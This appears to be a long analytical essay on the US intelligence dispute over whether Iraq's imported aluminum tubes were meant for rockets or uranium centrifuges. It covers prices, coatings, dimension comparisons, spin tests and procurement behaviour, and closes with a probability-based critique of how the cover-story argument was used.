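The majority noted in the NIE that Iraqi agents had agreed to pay up to $17.50 a tube, and took this as a sign of a special project of national interest. That was the highest price in the intelligence reports, most of which gave $15 to $16. The lowest was $10.

An Energy Department analyst tested the claim that $17.50 per tube was extravagant by asking an American manufacturer for a quote on 7075-T6 tubes of similar dimensions. The manufacturer quoted $19.27 each. The analyst had not specified tolerances, which could have raised the price. One American quote does not establish the world price, and a Chinese plant making 60,000 tubes might well charge less. But it is hard to call $17.50 extravagant when an American buyer with no sanctions to evade would have paid more for a less exact tube.

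Other prices also suggest that Iraq was not overpaying. Bashir Ibrahim, the trader in Amman, told Albright that Russian companies had wanted up to $37 a tube and that he had thought this was too much. After inflation, Iraq was paying less than it had for the same tubes in the 1980s. The tighter tolerances in later orders added only a few dollars per tube. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence concluded that the NIE wrongly suggested that Iraq was paying excessively high prices.

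### The coating and the finish

In his speech to the Security Council, Powell emphasized the tubes' surfaces. He said the latest batch had an anodized coating and extremely smooth walls, and asked why Iraq would go to such trouble over something that "would soon be blown into shrapnel". But the tube is the rocket's motor, not its warhead, and must stay in one piece while the propellant burns. Albright points out that even a small pit from corrosion can make the motor fail and kill the person firing it.

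Manufacturers therefore protect motor tubes against corrosion. The Americans paint the Mark 66. Anodizing does a similar job, and the Energy Department described it in the NIE as standard practice in missile construction. NGIC later told the Senate committee that anodizing gives military equipment the greatest resistance to corrosion and also helps paint stick. Iraq had particular reason to want anodized tubes because it was making only about 10,000 rockets a year, so some of the new tubes would be stored for up to ten years before use.

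Coating the tubes before machining them and then recoating the ends was cheaper than losing bare tubes to corrosion. Workers had to cut threads into the ends, which damaged the coating there, so it might seem more sensible to coat the tubes only after machining. Iraq had bought its older tubes bare for that reason and had lost many of them to corrosion.

The argument about smoothness was better in principle. NGIC explained that rocket makers either paint insulation onto the inner wall and then fill the tube with solid propellant, or slide in a ready-made block of propellant and hold it away from the wall with thin metal spacers. Minor imperfections in the wall make no difference with either method. This was a fair reason to think that a request for a flawless inner surface was excessive, although Iraqi engineers later explained the request by saying they feared the tubes would swell and stick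 in the launcher.

But the argument about smoothness did not apply to the tubes that Jordan had seized. Iraq had not specified an inner finish for them, and they were rough inside. According to the IAEA, their finish was worse than that of the tubes Iraq had declared in 1996. The CIA had decided that the seized tubes were for centrifuges before it saw the smoother ones, so smoothness cannot have persuaded it.

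### Judging a rocket part without the rocket

NGIC was the right agency to ask about rockets, and its analysts knew a good deal about them in general, but they lacked knowledge of the relevant one. Its two main rocket analysts did not know the dimensions of the Nasser 81. Its Iraq analyst told committee staff that he had not known what the Medusa was made of or what its specifications were. He had not read the Energy Department's papers, which gave the dimensions of Iraq's own rocket tubes. NGIC compared the tubes with the rockets it did know, found no match, and reported that the tubes were probably not for rockets.

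An analyst who knows about centrifuges can say that a tube would suit one, but has to know about rockets, including any the buyer already makes, to say that it is unsuitable for them. The CIA's phrase "any known conventional weapons application" obscured this requirement because it did not specify who had to know of the application. Failing to find a matching rocket is evidence against rocket use only to the extent that the analyst would probably have found one if it existed. NGIC had not looked at the most obvious candidate, so its failure to find a match was very weak evidence.

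NGIC also argued that 60,000 tubes were too few for the Nasser 81, because Iraq could fire that many rockets in less than a week of war. Its analyst did not know that Iraq had once held 160,000 tubes, or that some of the new requests were for more than 100,000. He also had no estimate of how fast Iraq could turn tubes into rockets. At the actual rate of about 10,000 a year, an order of 60,000 would have lasted six years.

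The CIA had grounds to think that Iraq had copied the Medusa, and one of its officers proposed finding out that rocket's exact dimensions and specifications. The agency rejected the proposal in early September 2002, reasoning that it did not need the information because it had already judged that the tubes were for centrifuges. That judgment rested partly on the opinion of NGIC, which had itself relied on the CIA and had formed its opinion without the Medusa's dimensions.

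The subject came up again in January 2003, when the CIA consulted the Pentagon's engineers. One of them noticed that the tubes' diameter was similar to that of an Italian rocket, the Medusa. He told the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence that he had advised the CIA to ask the foreign government for details, and that the CIA's analysts had said this was not an option. The CIA's centrifuge analyst denied that the engineers had suggested it. He said he had already tried twice to get information on the Medusa from that government and had received none. He also said he had withheld the tubes' wall thickness from the engineers because they were not cleared to see it, but the engineers remembered receiving it. The CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency did not obtain the Medusa's specifications until well after the invasion.

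## The argument that the tubes were suitable for centrifuges

Even if NGIC had been right about rockets, the CIA would still have had to show that the tubes made sense as centrifuge rotors. Its analysts moved among three claims: that Iraq could use the tubes in a centrifuge, that the tubes were well suited to one, and that Iraq intended them for one. Every agency accepted that Iraq could use them, but most centrifuge specialists outside the CIA denied that they were well suited. The charge that Iraq had restarted its nuclear program depended on Iraq's intent, which neither of the other claims could establish on its own.

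### What every agency accepted

Basic engineering calculations show that a properly made rotor of 7075-T6 aluminum can spin fast enough to separate uranium. All the US agencies and the IAEA agreed on this.

The Energy Department agreed only that Iraq could make rotors by modifying the tubes, and its analysts were thinking of changes ranging from machining the walls to melting the tubes down and starting again. If melting counts, Iraq could have made rotors from almost any supply of the alloy. One analyst told Senate staff that, with enough time and effort, you could also turn a Yugo, a cheap Yugoslav car, into a Cadillac. Iraq could also have made rotors from many of the rocket tubes it bought in the 1980s, as Albright points out, but the IAEA found no evidence that Iraq had diverted any of them.

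All the agencies thought the tubes could work in centrifuges. This was a good reason to keep the tubes out of Iraq, as was their place on a control list, but neither was evidence of what Iraq wanted them for. Yet the CIA pointed out the agreement when it told senior officials about the dispute, and many analysts at the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency came to treat the tubes' suitability for centrifuges as evidence that Iraq was restarting its nuclear program.

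The MID supplement of November 2001 opens by saying that Iraq was seeking tubes it "could use to construct gas centrifuge rotors". The next sentence says that, with the tubes, Iraq could within five to seven years have a cascade producing enough highly enriched uranium for weapons. The supplement thus moves in two sentences from a possible use of the tubes to a working enrichment plant. After the war, the CIA's defenders still relied on the agreement among all the agencies that the tubes could be adapted for rotors. An account of the affair excerpted by National Review mentions this agreement just before reporting that the agencies disagreed about the tubes' purpose.

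### The match with published designs

The CIA based its claim that the tubes were suitable mainly on comparisons with old centrifuges. In July 2001 it wrote that their dimensions "match those of a publicly available gas centrifuge design from the 1950s", meaning Gernot Zippe's. By October 2002, the claim in the NIE was that the tubes' inside diameter nearly matched Zippe's design, while their length and wall thickness were similar to those of a centrifuge by Jesse Beams, an American who developed early machines during the Manhattan Project. Zippe's design used magnetic bearings, while the Beams machine that Iraq tried to copy in the late 1980s used oil bearings, so the agencies called Iraq's version the oil centrifuge.

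The table compares the tubes with these machines. The figures are from the Senate committee, which corrected the CIA's chart, and the Zippe column describes whichever of his rotors is closest to the tubes.

| | Iraq's tubes | Closest Zippe rotor | Beams rotor | Iraq's oil centrifuge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 900 mm | 332 mm | about 900 mm | 651 mm |
| Inside diameter | 74.4 mm | 74.2 mm | 69.85 mm | 84 mm |
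| Outside diameter | 81 mm | 76.2 mm | 76.2 mm | 96 mm |
| Wall | 3.3 mm | 1 mm | 3.175 mm | 6 mm |
| Material | 7075-T6 | 2000-series aluminum, hardened | Duralumin, an older and weaker alloy | Duralumin |

The tubes' inside diameter is within 0.2 mm of the Zippe rotor's, but the tubes are nearly three times as long and their walls are more than three times as thick. They are close to the Beams rotor in length and wall thickness, but their inside diameter differs by about 4.5 mm. The Beams dimensions also depend on the version of the rotor. A footnote to the CIA's chart gave 6.35 mm as another value for the wall thickness, and Albright, working from a 1951 US government report, describes a common Beams rotor as 1,016 mm long with a wall of about 6.3 mm. The tubes do not match Iraq's own oil centrifuge in any dimension.

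The CIA's chart made the fit look better than this, in both wall thickness and outside diameter, because it gave the Zippe wall as 2.8 mm. Zippe's public report does not state a wall thickness. CIA analysts inferred a range of 1 to 2.8 mm from his other figures and put the top of the range in the chart. The chart's outside diameters, 74.2 to 81.9 mm, are exactly the inside diameters, 68.6 to 76.3 mm, plus two 2.8 mm walls. With 1 mm walls, the outside diameters would run from 70.6 to 78.3 mm, and Iraq's 81 mm tubes would fall outside that range.

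Energy Department analysts had told the CIA several times that Zippe's rotor walls were 1 mm thick, and when they asked Zippe himself, he confirmed that they were no thicker. The CIA still had some grounds for its position. The senior intelligence officer in charge of the NIE's nuclear section later said the department had admitted that Zippe built at least one thicker rotor. The department denied having admitted this, but one of its analysts conceded that the public report, probably the only source Iraqi engineers had, did not give a wall thickness. An Iraqi team might therefore have settled on a thick wall, but it would not then have been copying a machine that anyone knew to work.

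Matching some of the tubes' dimensions to one design and some to another was a worse mistake. Michael Levi's *Technical Difficulties* (2004), a Brookings Institution commentary, compares it to concluding that a living thing must be human because it weighs 50 pounds, like a child, and stands six feet tall, like an adult. Engineers can combine features of two machines, but nobody had run a centrifuge with this combination, and the features were incompatible. According to Albright, a Zippe-type rotor 81 mm wide would have to be shorter than about 400 mm unless Iraq joined sections with a special flexible coupling. Without that coupling, Iraq would have had to shorten the tubes, and their length would no longer have resembled that of Beams's design.

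Neither the CIA's analysts nor its outside contractors could say which design Iraq meant to follow. When Energy Department analysts asked about the design at the meeting on the draft NIE, the CIA's centrifuge analyst answered that the Iraqis were "tricky" and that he could not speculate. In January 2003 he briefed the IAEA in Vienna with a table that referred to "The Zippe" centrifuge. When asked which one he meant, he repeated that he meant *the* Zippe centrifuge. There were several, with published diameters of about 58, 70, 76 and 100 mm. He admitted only when pressed that there was more than one and that he had picked the one that suited his conclusion.

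### Building what it could

The CIA had a better argument than the match in specifications. Its first assessment, in April 2001, conceded that aluminum rotors would be inefficient and "a step backward" from the steel machines Iraq had been working on before the Gulf War. But it added that Iraq had used outdated enrichment methods before. One was the magnet-based method used at a plant that intelligence agencies had missed and inspectors uncovered in 1991. Under sanctions, Iraq might again have settled for a method it could manage, even if it knew of a better one.

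Iraq's record gave this argument some support. Its better centrifuges had rotors of maraging steel or carbon fiber, and it had trouble making either. Iraqi workshops made about 60 steel rotors, of which four passed inspection for size, and none ran in a centrifuge. On the advice of the German engineers who were helping them, the Iraqis switched to carbon fiber and secretly imported 30 finished rotors. They built two machines with these, one of which failed while coming up to speed and one of which worked. Aluminum-rotor machines were the only kind Iraq had built without extensive foreign help, so an analyst who doubted it could find such help again had some reason to expect aluminum.

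The Energy Department replied that Iraq would more likely return to a centrifuge with a carbon fiber rotor. Iraq had a full set of drawings for that machine and some experience running it, and European industry had already proved the design. Switching to an 81 mm aluminum rotor would mean starting development over.

Iraq's aluminum oil centrifuge vibrated badly, leaked at its seals, used too much power and never came near its intended speed. According to Albright, the Iraqis abandoned it in 1989 without having put any uranium gas into it. Iraq had shown that it could make an aluminum rotor, but not that it could enrich uranium with one. In the Energy Department's view, nobody, including the United States and Beams himself, had ever taken the Beams design beyond single machines or pilot work.

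Each side was therefore predicting that Iraq would do something difficult. The Energy Department expected a design whose rotors Iraq would probably have had to import, and the CIA expected one that had never worked. On this evidence, a reasonable person could still have considered an aluminum centrifuge possible.

If Iraq was desperate enough to use poor tubes, the centrifuge theory no longer predicted a good fit, so the CIA could not also cite a good fit as evidence for it. The argument from desperation explains why an analyst should not rule out centrifuges when the tubes look wrong for them. It gives no reason to prefer centrifuges to rockets, since Iraq had the same troubles with steel and carbon fiber whatever it wanted the tubes for.

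### Oak Ridge and the Energy Department

The CIA asked for help from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, an Energy Department lab that had housed the American centrifuge program. The CIA's own centrifuge analyst had worked in that program until the government canceled it in 1985. Oak Ridge concluded that tubes of this diameter could technically be used to enrich uranium but were poorly suited to it. The carbon-fiber centrifuge that Iraq ran before the Gulf War could do four to five times as much separation as one built with these tubes.

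The Energy Department set out its objections in an eight-page analysis in August 2001. The tubes were narrower than the rotor of any centrifuge known to have operated in a plant, and about half the width of Iraq's prewar prototype. The department thought a rotor this small would cause design and operating problems that veterans of the old program would readily understand.

Wall thickness was a more serious problem. The department estimated that a wall three times as thick as usual would triple the rotor's weight and rotational energy, and Iraq would need to do a good deal of research to develop bearings and a suspension that could handle the load. Iraq could instead machine the walls down from 3.3 mm to 1 mm, but this would remove about 70 percent of the metal, and a buyer who wants thin-walled rotors has little reason to specify such thick tubes.

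Machining would also have removed the features that the CIA found most suspicious. The agency argued that Iraq's tight tolerances pointed to centrifuges. The Energy Department found the tolerances two to five times looser than it would expect for an aluminum rotor, and said that tubes meant for use as delivered should have tolerances of around 0.01 mm. The tubes were not precise enough to use without machining, and if Iraq planned to shave them, it was paying for precision that it would cut away. Albright notes that Iraq would have had to shave the walls in any case to balance the rotor.

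Machining the tubes would also have removed the anodized coating wherever the lathe cut. Bare aluminum already resists uranium hexafluoride, the gas used in centrifuges, and the Energy Department warned that a coating would add uncertainties that engineers would have to resolve before they could run the machine. Zippe told the department's analysts that he had not anodized his rotors. CIA and Defense Intelligence Agency analysts accepted that the coating was unnecessary but thought the Iraqis believed otherwise. Their evidence included a human source's report from November 2002, a month after the NIE, that Iraq had anodized the rotors of its early Beams-type machine. The Energy Department answered that the same source had earlier connected the anodizing with gaseous diffusion, a different enrichment method, and that Iraq's disclosures to the IAEA did not support the new version.

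The agencies also drew opposite conclusions from Iraq's pressure tests. The majority wrote in the NIE that Iraq had filled tubes to a pressure that stressed the walls about as much as spinning would stress a rotor. The figure may well have been right, but rocket motors are routinely tested this way. The Department of Energy explained in its September 2002 note that the normal tests of metal for high-speed machinery include spinning it. The CIA's contractors agreed that pressure tests were unusual for centrifuge parts but thought they could substitute for other tests.

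The Energy Department called a centrifuge application "credible but unlikely". Colleagues at Oak Ridge had asked Houston Wood, a centrifuge expert at the University of Virginia, for an independent opinion in 2001, and he also thought it unlikely. One department analyst's first reaction was that "we should just give them the tubes" if Iraq really meant to make rotors from them, because he was so pessimistic about such rotors.

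The CIA did find its own technical support. The account in National Review mentions a "red team" of experienced people from Oak Ridge, and in September 2002 the agency's contractors, working only from material the CIA gave them, reported that the tubes were consistent with the design requirements of rotors. An administration official told the *New York Times* that month that the best experts at laboratories like Oak Ridge backed the CIA. But the head of Oak Ridge's intelligence office later told Senate staff that the vast majority of scientists at the Energy Department and its laboratories did not agree with the agency.

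### The spin tests

The CIA also tried to settle suitability by experiment. By the time of the NIE, a contractor had taken a tube built to the specifications of the seized ones and spun it at 60,000 revolutions per minute (rpm). Nobody had balanced the tube first, and the NIE called the result only a rough indication that the tube would do as a rotor. It was rougher than it sounded. A Zippe centrifuge of about this inside diameter runs at 90,000 rpm, and the stress in a spinning tube rises with the square of its speed:

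(60,000 ÷ 90,000)² ≈ 0.44

The tube had survived less than half the stress of normal operation.

On 28 January 2003, a week before Colin Powell spoke to the Security Council, the CIA issued a report that described five later tests at higher speeds. Four failed or were stopped because of unexplained imbalance or equipment trouble. In the fifth, according to the report, a section of tube ran at 90,000 rpm for two hours.

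After questions from the Energy Department, the CIA issued a corrected version on 5 May 2003, after the invasion. Only one of the 31 tests had brought a sample to 90,000 rpm with no apparent deformation, and it had run for 65 minutes, not two hours. Three more samples had reached between 95,000 and 100,100 rpm, where excessive vibration deformed them. The CIA still concluded that the tubes were strong enough for 90,000 rpm. Its analysts argued that the first results had mixed tube failures with failures of the test equipment, which was a fair complaint because faulty equipment can make a sound tube fail.

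The Energy Department drew the opposite conclusion from the same figures. Rotors in an enrichment plant run day and night for years, and one analyst said that briefly running a car engine at 6,500 rpm does not prove that you can drive across the country that way. The department therefore wanted the tubes to survive to roughly 108,000 rpm, a margin of about 20 percent above operating speed. Engineers normally spin a part until it breaks to measure its reserve strength, but the contractors had properly done this with only a few samples. By the department's count, those failed at between 96,000 and 100,100 rpm, or 7 to 11 percent above operating speed.

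Before the tests, the department thought them pointless because everyone already agreed, based on calculations, that well-made tubes of this alloy could withstand the speed. The CIA wanted the tests to confirm this, but the samples deformed at much lower stresses than expected, which gave the agency's opponents grounds to doubt it. In May 2003 the department wrote that these particular tubes had structural imperfections that "would have precluded their use in a centrifuge." Better tubes from the same order might have done well, but the tests did not show that they would.

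The CIA did not ask the Energy Department to help with the tests until the spring of 2003. When Senate staff asked why, the CIA's centrifuge analyst said that the agency had paid for the tests and that "we were trying to prove some things that we wanted to prove".

In June 2003 the *Financial Times* reported that France had spun one of the tubes at 98,000 rpm. According to Albright, French officials told a senior IAEA official that they had never done the experiment, and the IAEA official suggested that the number might have been an estimate.

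### What the number of tubes showed

Both sides thought the size of the order supported their case. They largely agreed on how well a centrifuge made from the tubes would perform. The Energy Department calculated in August 2001 that Iraq would need 10,000 to 14,000 machines to produce enough uranium for one weapon a year, and the CIA estimated in the NIE that 25,000 machines would produce enough for two.

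Iraq had ordered 60,000 tubes, each long enough for at least two short rotors:

60,000 tubes × 2 rotors = 120,000 rotors

120,000 ÷ 14,000 ≈ 9 weapons a year; 120,000 ÷ 10,000 = 12 weapons a year

The department itself estimated that the order would supply 100,000 to 150,000 centrifuges, which could make 170 to 260 kg of highly enriched uranium a year, enough for eight to ten weapons. Iraq later sought 114,000 tubes, almost twice as many as in the earlier order.

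The CIA concluded from the size of the order that Iraq had moved past experiments and was preparing a full-scale plant. The Energy Department thought the order was far larger than a bomb program could use. Only Russia and Urenco were then known to operate more than 10,000 centrifuges. Even if Iraq made 20 good machines a day, which the department considered a lot for Iraqi industry, making 60,000 would take well over a decade. Each machine would also need bearings, end caps and a casing, and no one had seen Iraq trying to buy those in such numbers.

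The CIA answered that Iraq habitually bought too much and would want to choose the best 10,000 to 20,000 tubes. This reply had some merit, since Iraq had rejected all but four of its 60 steel rotors and spare tubes cost only $15 each. But it weakened the agency's own reading of the order. If Iraq bought three to six times as many tubes as it needed, the size of the order was weak evidence of the size of the plant.

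An order of 60,000 tubes is about what one would expect from a rocket program, since Iraq had once held more than twice that many for rockets. A centrifuge program could also have needed that many if it wasted a great deal of them. The number therefore favors rockets, but only moderately, because no one knew much about Iraq's buying plans.

The order looks less excessive if the centrifuges are assumed to perform worse. Some experts feared that such a narrow machine would leak uranium gas from the top of the rotor. Albright cites a calculation that E. von Halle, a retired Oak Ridge specialist, presented in October 2003. It implies that a loss of 0.1 percent would raise the CIA's figure of 25,000 machines to about 43,000, and a loss of 0.2 percent would raise it to more than 65,000. With losses that high, Iraq could have used many more of the tubes, but it would have had much less reason to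 choose them.

### A centrifuge designed around the tube

Critics of the CIA came to believe that its analysts had designed a centrifuge around the tubes instead of using the tubes to work out what Iraq wanted them for. Albright gives the example of the agency's centrifuge analyst, who presented his case to the IAEA in Vienna in July 2001. The analyst argued that a tube cut to length and machined down would weigh about as much as an old Zippe rotor. Energy Department experts had already pointed out that he had left out the end caps and the baffle, which a rotor needs to work, and that adding them made it too heavy. He added the missing weight and compensated by thinning the wall from 3.3 mm to 1 mm. He did not persuade the IAEA experts, who, unlike him, had built and run Zippe-type aluminum centrifuges at Urenco in the 1970s.

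Designing a centrifuge around these tubes would have made sense if Iraq could get no others, but its engineers had written the specification and its buyers had turned down a standard size. If they wanted rotors, they could have asked for tubes more like rotors. The CIA could reply that Iraq chose a rocket's dimensions as a disguise, but then the dimensions would not be evidence that the tubes were for centrifuges.

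The method could also have matched almost any strong aluminum tube to a centrifuge. An analyst could choose among several Zippe rotors, take the remaining dimensions from Beams, and allow for cutting and shaving the tube. The same steps would have worked for a 70 mm or 100 mm tube, so the match with Iraq's tubes was weak evidence for the centrifuge theory.

The table that the analyst took to Vienna in January 2003 listed the Beams and Zippe centrifuges beside Iraq's tubes but left out Iraq's rocket, although he had its dimensions. Because the table compared the tubes only with centrifuges, readers could use it only to judge which centrifuge the tubes resembled most. One participant told Albright that senior US officials also saw the table and were unlikely to notice that the rocket was missing.

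A fair comparison would have listed every plausible use, including anything the buyer was already known to make, before anyone compared the tubes with a particular design. It would then have taken one complete design at a time and recorded each change needed to turn a tube, as ordered, into the finished part. For Zippe's rotor, Iraq would have had to cut the tube to well under half its length, remove most of the wall, balance what was left, and accept a different alloy and a slightly wider bore. Iraq could not have made the Beams rotor in the CIA's chart from these tubes, because a lathe cannot narrow a 74.4 mm bore to 69.85 mm. For the Nasser 81, Iraq only had to trim the tube and thread its ends.

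## Inferring purpose from how the tubes were bought

The agencies that favored centrifuges also argued from Iraq's conduct as a buyer. Iraq hid behind front companies and approached one supplier after another, and Saddam Hussein was reportedly following the effort personally. The majority in the NIE cited all this, along with the tubes' alloy and tolerances, as evidence of a nuclear purpose.

A buyer's conduct can show what a purchase is for only if the buyer would have acted differently with another purpose in mind. Iraq would have taken many of the same steps to get the tubes whether it wanted them for rockets or for centrifuges.

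### Front companies and false stories

The majority wrote in the NIE that Iraq had insisted on shipping the tubes through other countries to hide where they would end up. They thought this resembled Iraq's nuclear buying before the Gulf War and went beyond its usual concealment since then. Iraq certainly did conceal the purchase. Besides the story about flanges and pulleys, the account in National Review describes an Iraqi agent who tried to get the seized tubes released by claiming they were for race car components in Lebanon.

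Iraq could not have bought the tubes openly even for rockets, because UN rules prohibited the import whatever the purpose. The Energy Department argued in its dissent that Iraq would also use front companies for important conventional weapons, since other governments would try to stop those shipments. CIA analysts who followed Iraq's trade under the UN's Oil-for-Food program, which let Iraq sell oil to pay for civilian goods, told Senate staff that Iraq used intermediaries even for everyday items it could have bought legally.

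The majority would have had a better argument if they had shown that Iraq hid its tube purchases more carefully than its other arms purchases, but in several respects Iraq hardly hid the tube purchases.

### Open tenders and faxed specifications

Iraq's agents sometimes advertised for bidders on aluminum industry websites. Garry Cordukes, the Australian supplier, told Albright that he and the buyers communicated by ordinary telephone, e-mail and fax, and that intelligence agencies could probably have monitored them easily.

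Al Najah, the trading company that took over the contract, was no more careful. It worked through TT S.A., the Dubai branch of an Indian company, and normally faxed its messages there. Its faxes to foreign companies often gave the tubes' exact dimensions and tolerances. Al Najah's owner, Muntasir Awni, used the code name "Abu Arjun" in his messages, but he told the IAEA that he had picked it himself. His documents had no security markings, and he was free to share the specifications. He sometimes used a courier, but only for convenience.

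Before 1991, by contrast, Iraq had acquired large numbers of centrifuge components in secret. Mahdi Obeidi, who ran the centrifuge program then, told Albright after the invasion that security for the tube purchases was poor and that he would have arranged far better security for centrifuge parts. As early as April 2001, Energy Department analysts wrote that the use of several agents, the quotes from suppliers in many places and the haggling over price looked more like an ordinary Iraqi military purchase than a major purchase for a secret weapons program.

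The open tenders do not prove that the tubes were for rockets. A government might deliberately use traders who do not know what they are buying, and an ordinary-looking order may attract less attention than a secretive one. But an analyst who explains the tenders this way cannot also cite exceptional secrecy as a sign of a nuclear purpose.

### Persistence

The majority also wrote that Iraq's agents had been unusually persistent in seeking foreign sources, often abandoning their traditional caution toward new suppliers. Colin Powell told the Security Council that Iraq had tried to get tubes from 11 countries. The Senate committee received no intelligence showing that this persistence was unusual, and concluded that the persistence suggested a conventional purchase more than a covert nuclear one. Contacting more suppliers increased the risk that one of them would report the specification.

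The majority's two arguments about Iraq's habits were also in tension. The majority took the shipping arrangements as a sign of a nuclear purpose because they resembled Iraq's past nuclear purchases, and took the approaches to many suppliers as a sign of the same purpose because they departed from Iraq's usual caution.

The traders had their own reasons to persist. Ahmed al-Barak, the Baghdad trader who took the first contract, had received a fixed sum for 60,000 tubes. When he failed to deliver, the government threatened him with jail. Prices had risen by then, so the money would buy only 54,000 tubes. Under Iraqi law, he had to supply the other 6,000 at his own expense. He fled the country. Al Najah took on the 54,000 and a further order for 60,000, which is where the figure of 114,000 came from. TT S.A. then tried Austria, France, Italy, Germany and Turkey without success, and by the end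 of 2002 Al Najah was in default as well. US analysts probably could not have known most of this at the time, but they did not need the details to see that a trader with a contract to fill will keep trying to buy.

### Saddam Hussein's interest

In the NIE, the majority took Saddam Hussein's personal interest in the tubes as a sign of high national priority, based on one report from a foreign intelligence service that he was closely following the purchase and analysis of 114,000 tubes in late August 2002. The WMD Commission's *Report to the President of the United States* (2005) describes a dispute over this claim that the NIE's readers were not told about. One CIA officer said the foreign service's officer had made the remark about Saddam, but another CIA officer at the meeting remembered the exchange differently.

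Even if the report was accurate, Saddam might have been following the next shipment because he feared losing it too, since the United States had already stopped one and the IAEA had become involved. A second report described the deputy prime minister's interest in some urgently needed shipments, apparently of tubes. But he also ran the Military Industrialization Commission, and buying parts for weapons was his job.

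A dictator is still more likely to follow a bomb program closely than a supply of artillery rockets, so a reliable report of his interest would have been some evidence for centrifuges. Awni's account points the other way, because he told inspectors that he was under far more pressure to complete a plant for ammonium perchlorate, an ingredient of solid rocket fuel. It would be odd for Iraq to give the central component of a nuclear program lower priority than that plant, although a trader might not have known what the tubes were for.

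### Tubes too wide for the rocket

One report was potentially much better evidence of the tubes' purpose. According to the WMD Commission, the agencies had learned that someone had asked a potential supplier for tubes 84 mm in diameter. Such tubes could not be used in an 81 mm rocket, but the extra width would have been welcome in a centrifuge. The request would be hard to explain by rockets alone if it came from Iraq, but the Iraq Survey Group later found no clear indication that it did.

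### What else Iraq was buying

Iraq was also trying to buy magnets, high-speed balancing machines and machine tools. A centrifuge plant needs all of these, and the majority cited them in the NIE as further signs of an enrichment program. But they are also dual-use items, and the intelligence reports linked the magnets to Iraq's missile program.

The NIE contained mistakes about these purchases. The majority wrote that many of the staff for a planned magnet factory had worked on centrifuges before the Gulf War. Those staff had actually worked on Iraq's magnet-based enrichment method, which was a good reason for a magnet factory to employ them. The majority also confused two front companies. The company behind the first tube order was looking for machines for high-speed spin testing, while a different company, also involved in buying tubes, wanted the balancing machines.

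Correcting the second mistake did not weaken the case much, because centrifuge builders spin-test their materials. The weakness was the link between the purchases. CIA analysts acknowledged to Senate staff that procurement companies often handle unrelated orders, so a company that buys both tubes and balancing machines may be buying them for different customers. The Indian group behind TT S.A. was reportedly also helping Iraq with the perchlorate plant, but for the same reason this is weak evidence that the tubes were for rockets.

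Several weak signs can add up to a strong case if each has a different innocent explanation, because all of those explanations would have to be true at once. But Iraq's missile and rocket work alone could explain much of the list. The Energy Department still accepted that the other purchases, along with reports that Iraq was seeking uranium in Africa, showed that Iraq was restarting a nuclear program without the tubes. The WMD Commission called that position flawed.

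The absence of orders for other centrifuge parts was more informative. Albright calculates that Iraq would have needed 50,000 end caps, 50,000 bearings, and 25,000 casings for the 25,000 machines in the CIA's estimate. Many of these parts require specialized metals or oils that Iraq could not legally import.

The lack of such orders counts against the claim that the tubes were for centrifuges only if the agencies would probably have noticed the orders. US agencies had missed a great deal of Iraq's nuclear buying before 1991, so they could not assume they would catch everything. But they had caught the tube order early, and critics of the CIA argued during the dispute that buyers this careless would have exposed their other orders too. The CIA could have answered that Iraq meant to make the remaining parts at home, or to buy them once it had the tubes. Either was possible, but both were less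 plausible for a larger plant, and the CIA had inferred from the number of tubes that Iraq was past the experimental stage.

### An example with invented numbers

The force of a piece of evidence depends on a ratio: how probable it is if the tubes are for centrifuges, divided by how probable it is if they are for rockets. Multiplying the earlier odds by this ratio gives the new odds:

new odds = old odds × P(evidence | centrifuges) ÷ P(evidence | rockets)

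The numbers below are invented to illustrate the reasoning. An analyst starts by considering the tubes equally likely to be for centrifuges or rockets. He then learns that Iraq is hiding the purchase, and later that the tubes exactly match those of a rocket Iraq declared years ago. For simplicity, the example treats these two facts as independent given the tubes' purpose.

| Evidence | Probability if centrifuges | Probability if rockets | Chance of centrifuges afterward |
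|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | – | 50% |
| Iraq hides the purchase | 0.95 | 0.90 | 51% |
| The tubes match a declared rocket | 0.05 | 0.90 | 6% |
| The same match, dismissed as a cover story | 0.90 | 0.90 | 51% |

Secrecy changes the analyst's estimate by about one percentage point, because Iraq would almost certainly be secretive whether the tubes were for rockets or centrifuges. The match with the rocket's dimensions changes it a great deal, because someone copying that rocket would nearly always order those dimensions. Someone designing a centrifuge rotor could choose among many diameters, lengths and wall thicknesses, and would seldom arrive at the same ones by chance.

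The last row replaces the row above it. The analyst now supposes that Iraq chose the rocket's dimensions to disguise a centrifuge program, so he expects a match whatever the tubes are for. The two probabilities are equal and cancel out, which returns him to 51%. He has removed the best evidence against centrifuges by changing one assumption, without finding any new evidence for them.

### The cover story

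The CIA told senior officials that the rocket explanation was probably a cover story, and suggested that Iraq might be exploiting press reports of the disagreement among US agencies. NGIC went further, calling the explanation "a poorly disguised cover story". It in effect treated Iraq's denial as evidence that the tubes were for centrifuges, reasoning that Iraq was offering the rocket explanation because it knew that its nuclear plans had been exposed.

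The WMD Commission concluded that in some quarters the centrifuge theory had become one that "literally could not be disproved", because analysts read both confirming and contradictory facts as support. Probability theory rules this out. An analyst's present estimate has to be an average of the estimates he would hold after each possible finding, weighted by how likely each finding is:

P(centrifuges) = P(match) × P(centrifuges | match) + P(no match) × P(centrifuges | no match)

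If a match would raise the estimate, the lack of one must lower it. The CIA and NGIC had argued that the tubes were for centrifuges because the tubes suited no known rocket, so the agencies could not consistently treat the existence of a suitable rocket as further evidence for centrifuges.

Still, analysts had some reason to suspect a cover story. Iraq had deceived inspectors after the Gulf War, and the analysts were determined not to be fooled again. The WMD Commission accepted this history as a reasonable starting premise but faulted the analysts for letting it become a presumption. The CIA's nuclear analysts told the commission that only specific information from a reliable and very well-placed human source could have led them to conclude that Iraq was not rebuilding its program. Robert Jervis, a political scientist at Columbia University and former CIA analyst, found the same tendency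 in the agencies' work on Iraq and on the fall of the Shah of Iran. In a passage of his book *Why Intelligence Fails* quoted by the Shepherd Express, a Milwaukee newspaper, he wrote that people's "expectations and needs" strongly influenced what they saw in the evidence.

An analyst can take deception seriously without letting it cancel the match entirely. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a centrifuge program in Iraq's position would copy a rocket's dimensions as a disguise one time in five, and otherwise would match them only 5% of the time:

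P(match | centrifuges) = 0.20 × 1 + 0.80 × 0.05 = 0.24

The chance that the tubes were for centrifuges, given both the secrecy and the match, is then about 22%. That is nearly four times the 6% in the table, and an official might well think it high enough to justify stopping the shipment. But it falls far short of "compelling evidence", the majority's phrase in the NIE. To return to 51%, the analyst would have to believe that a centrifuge program would use this disguise almost nine times in ten.

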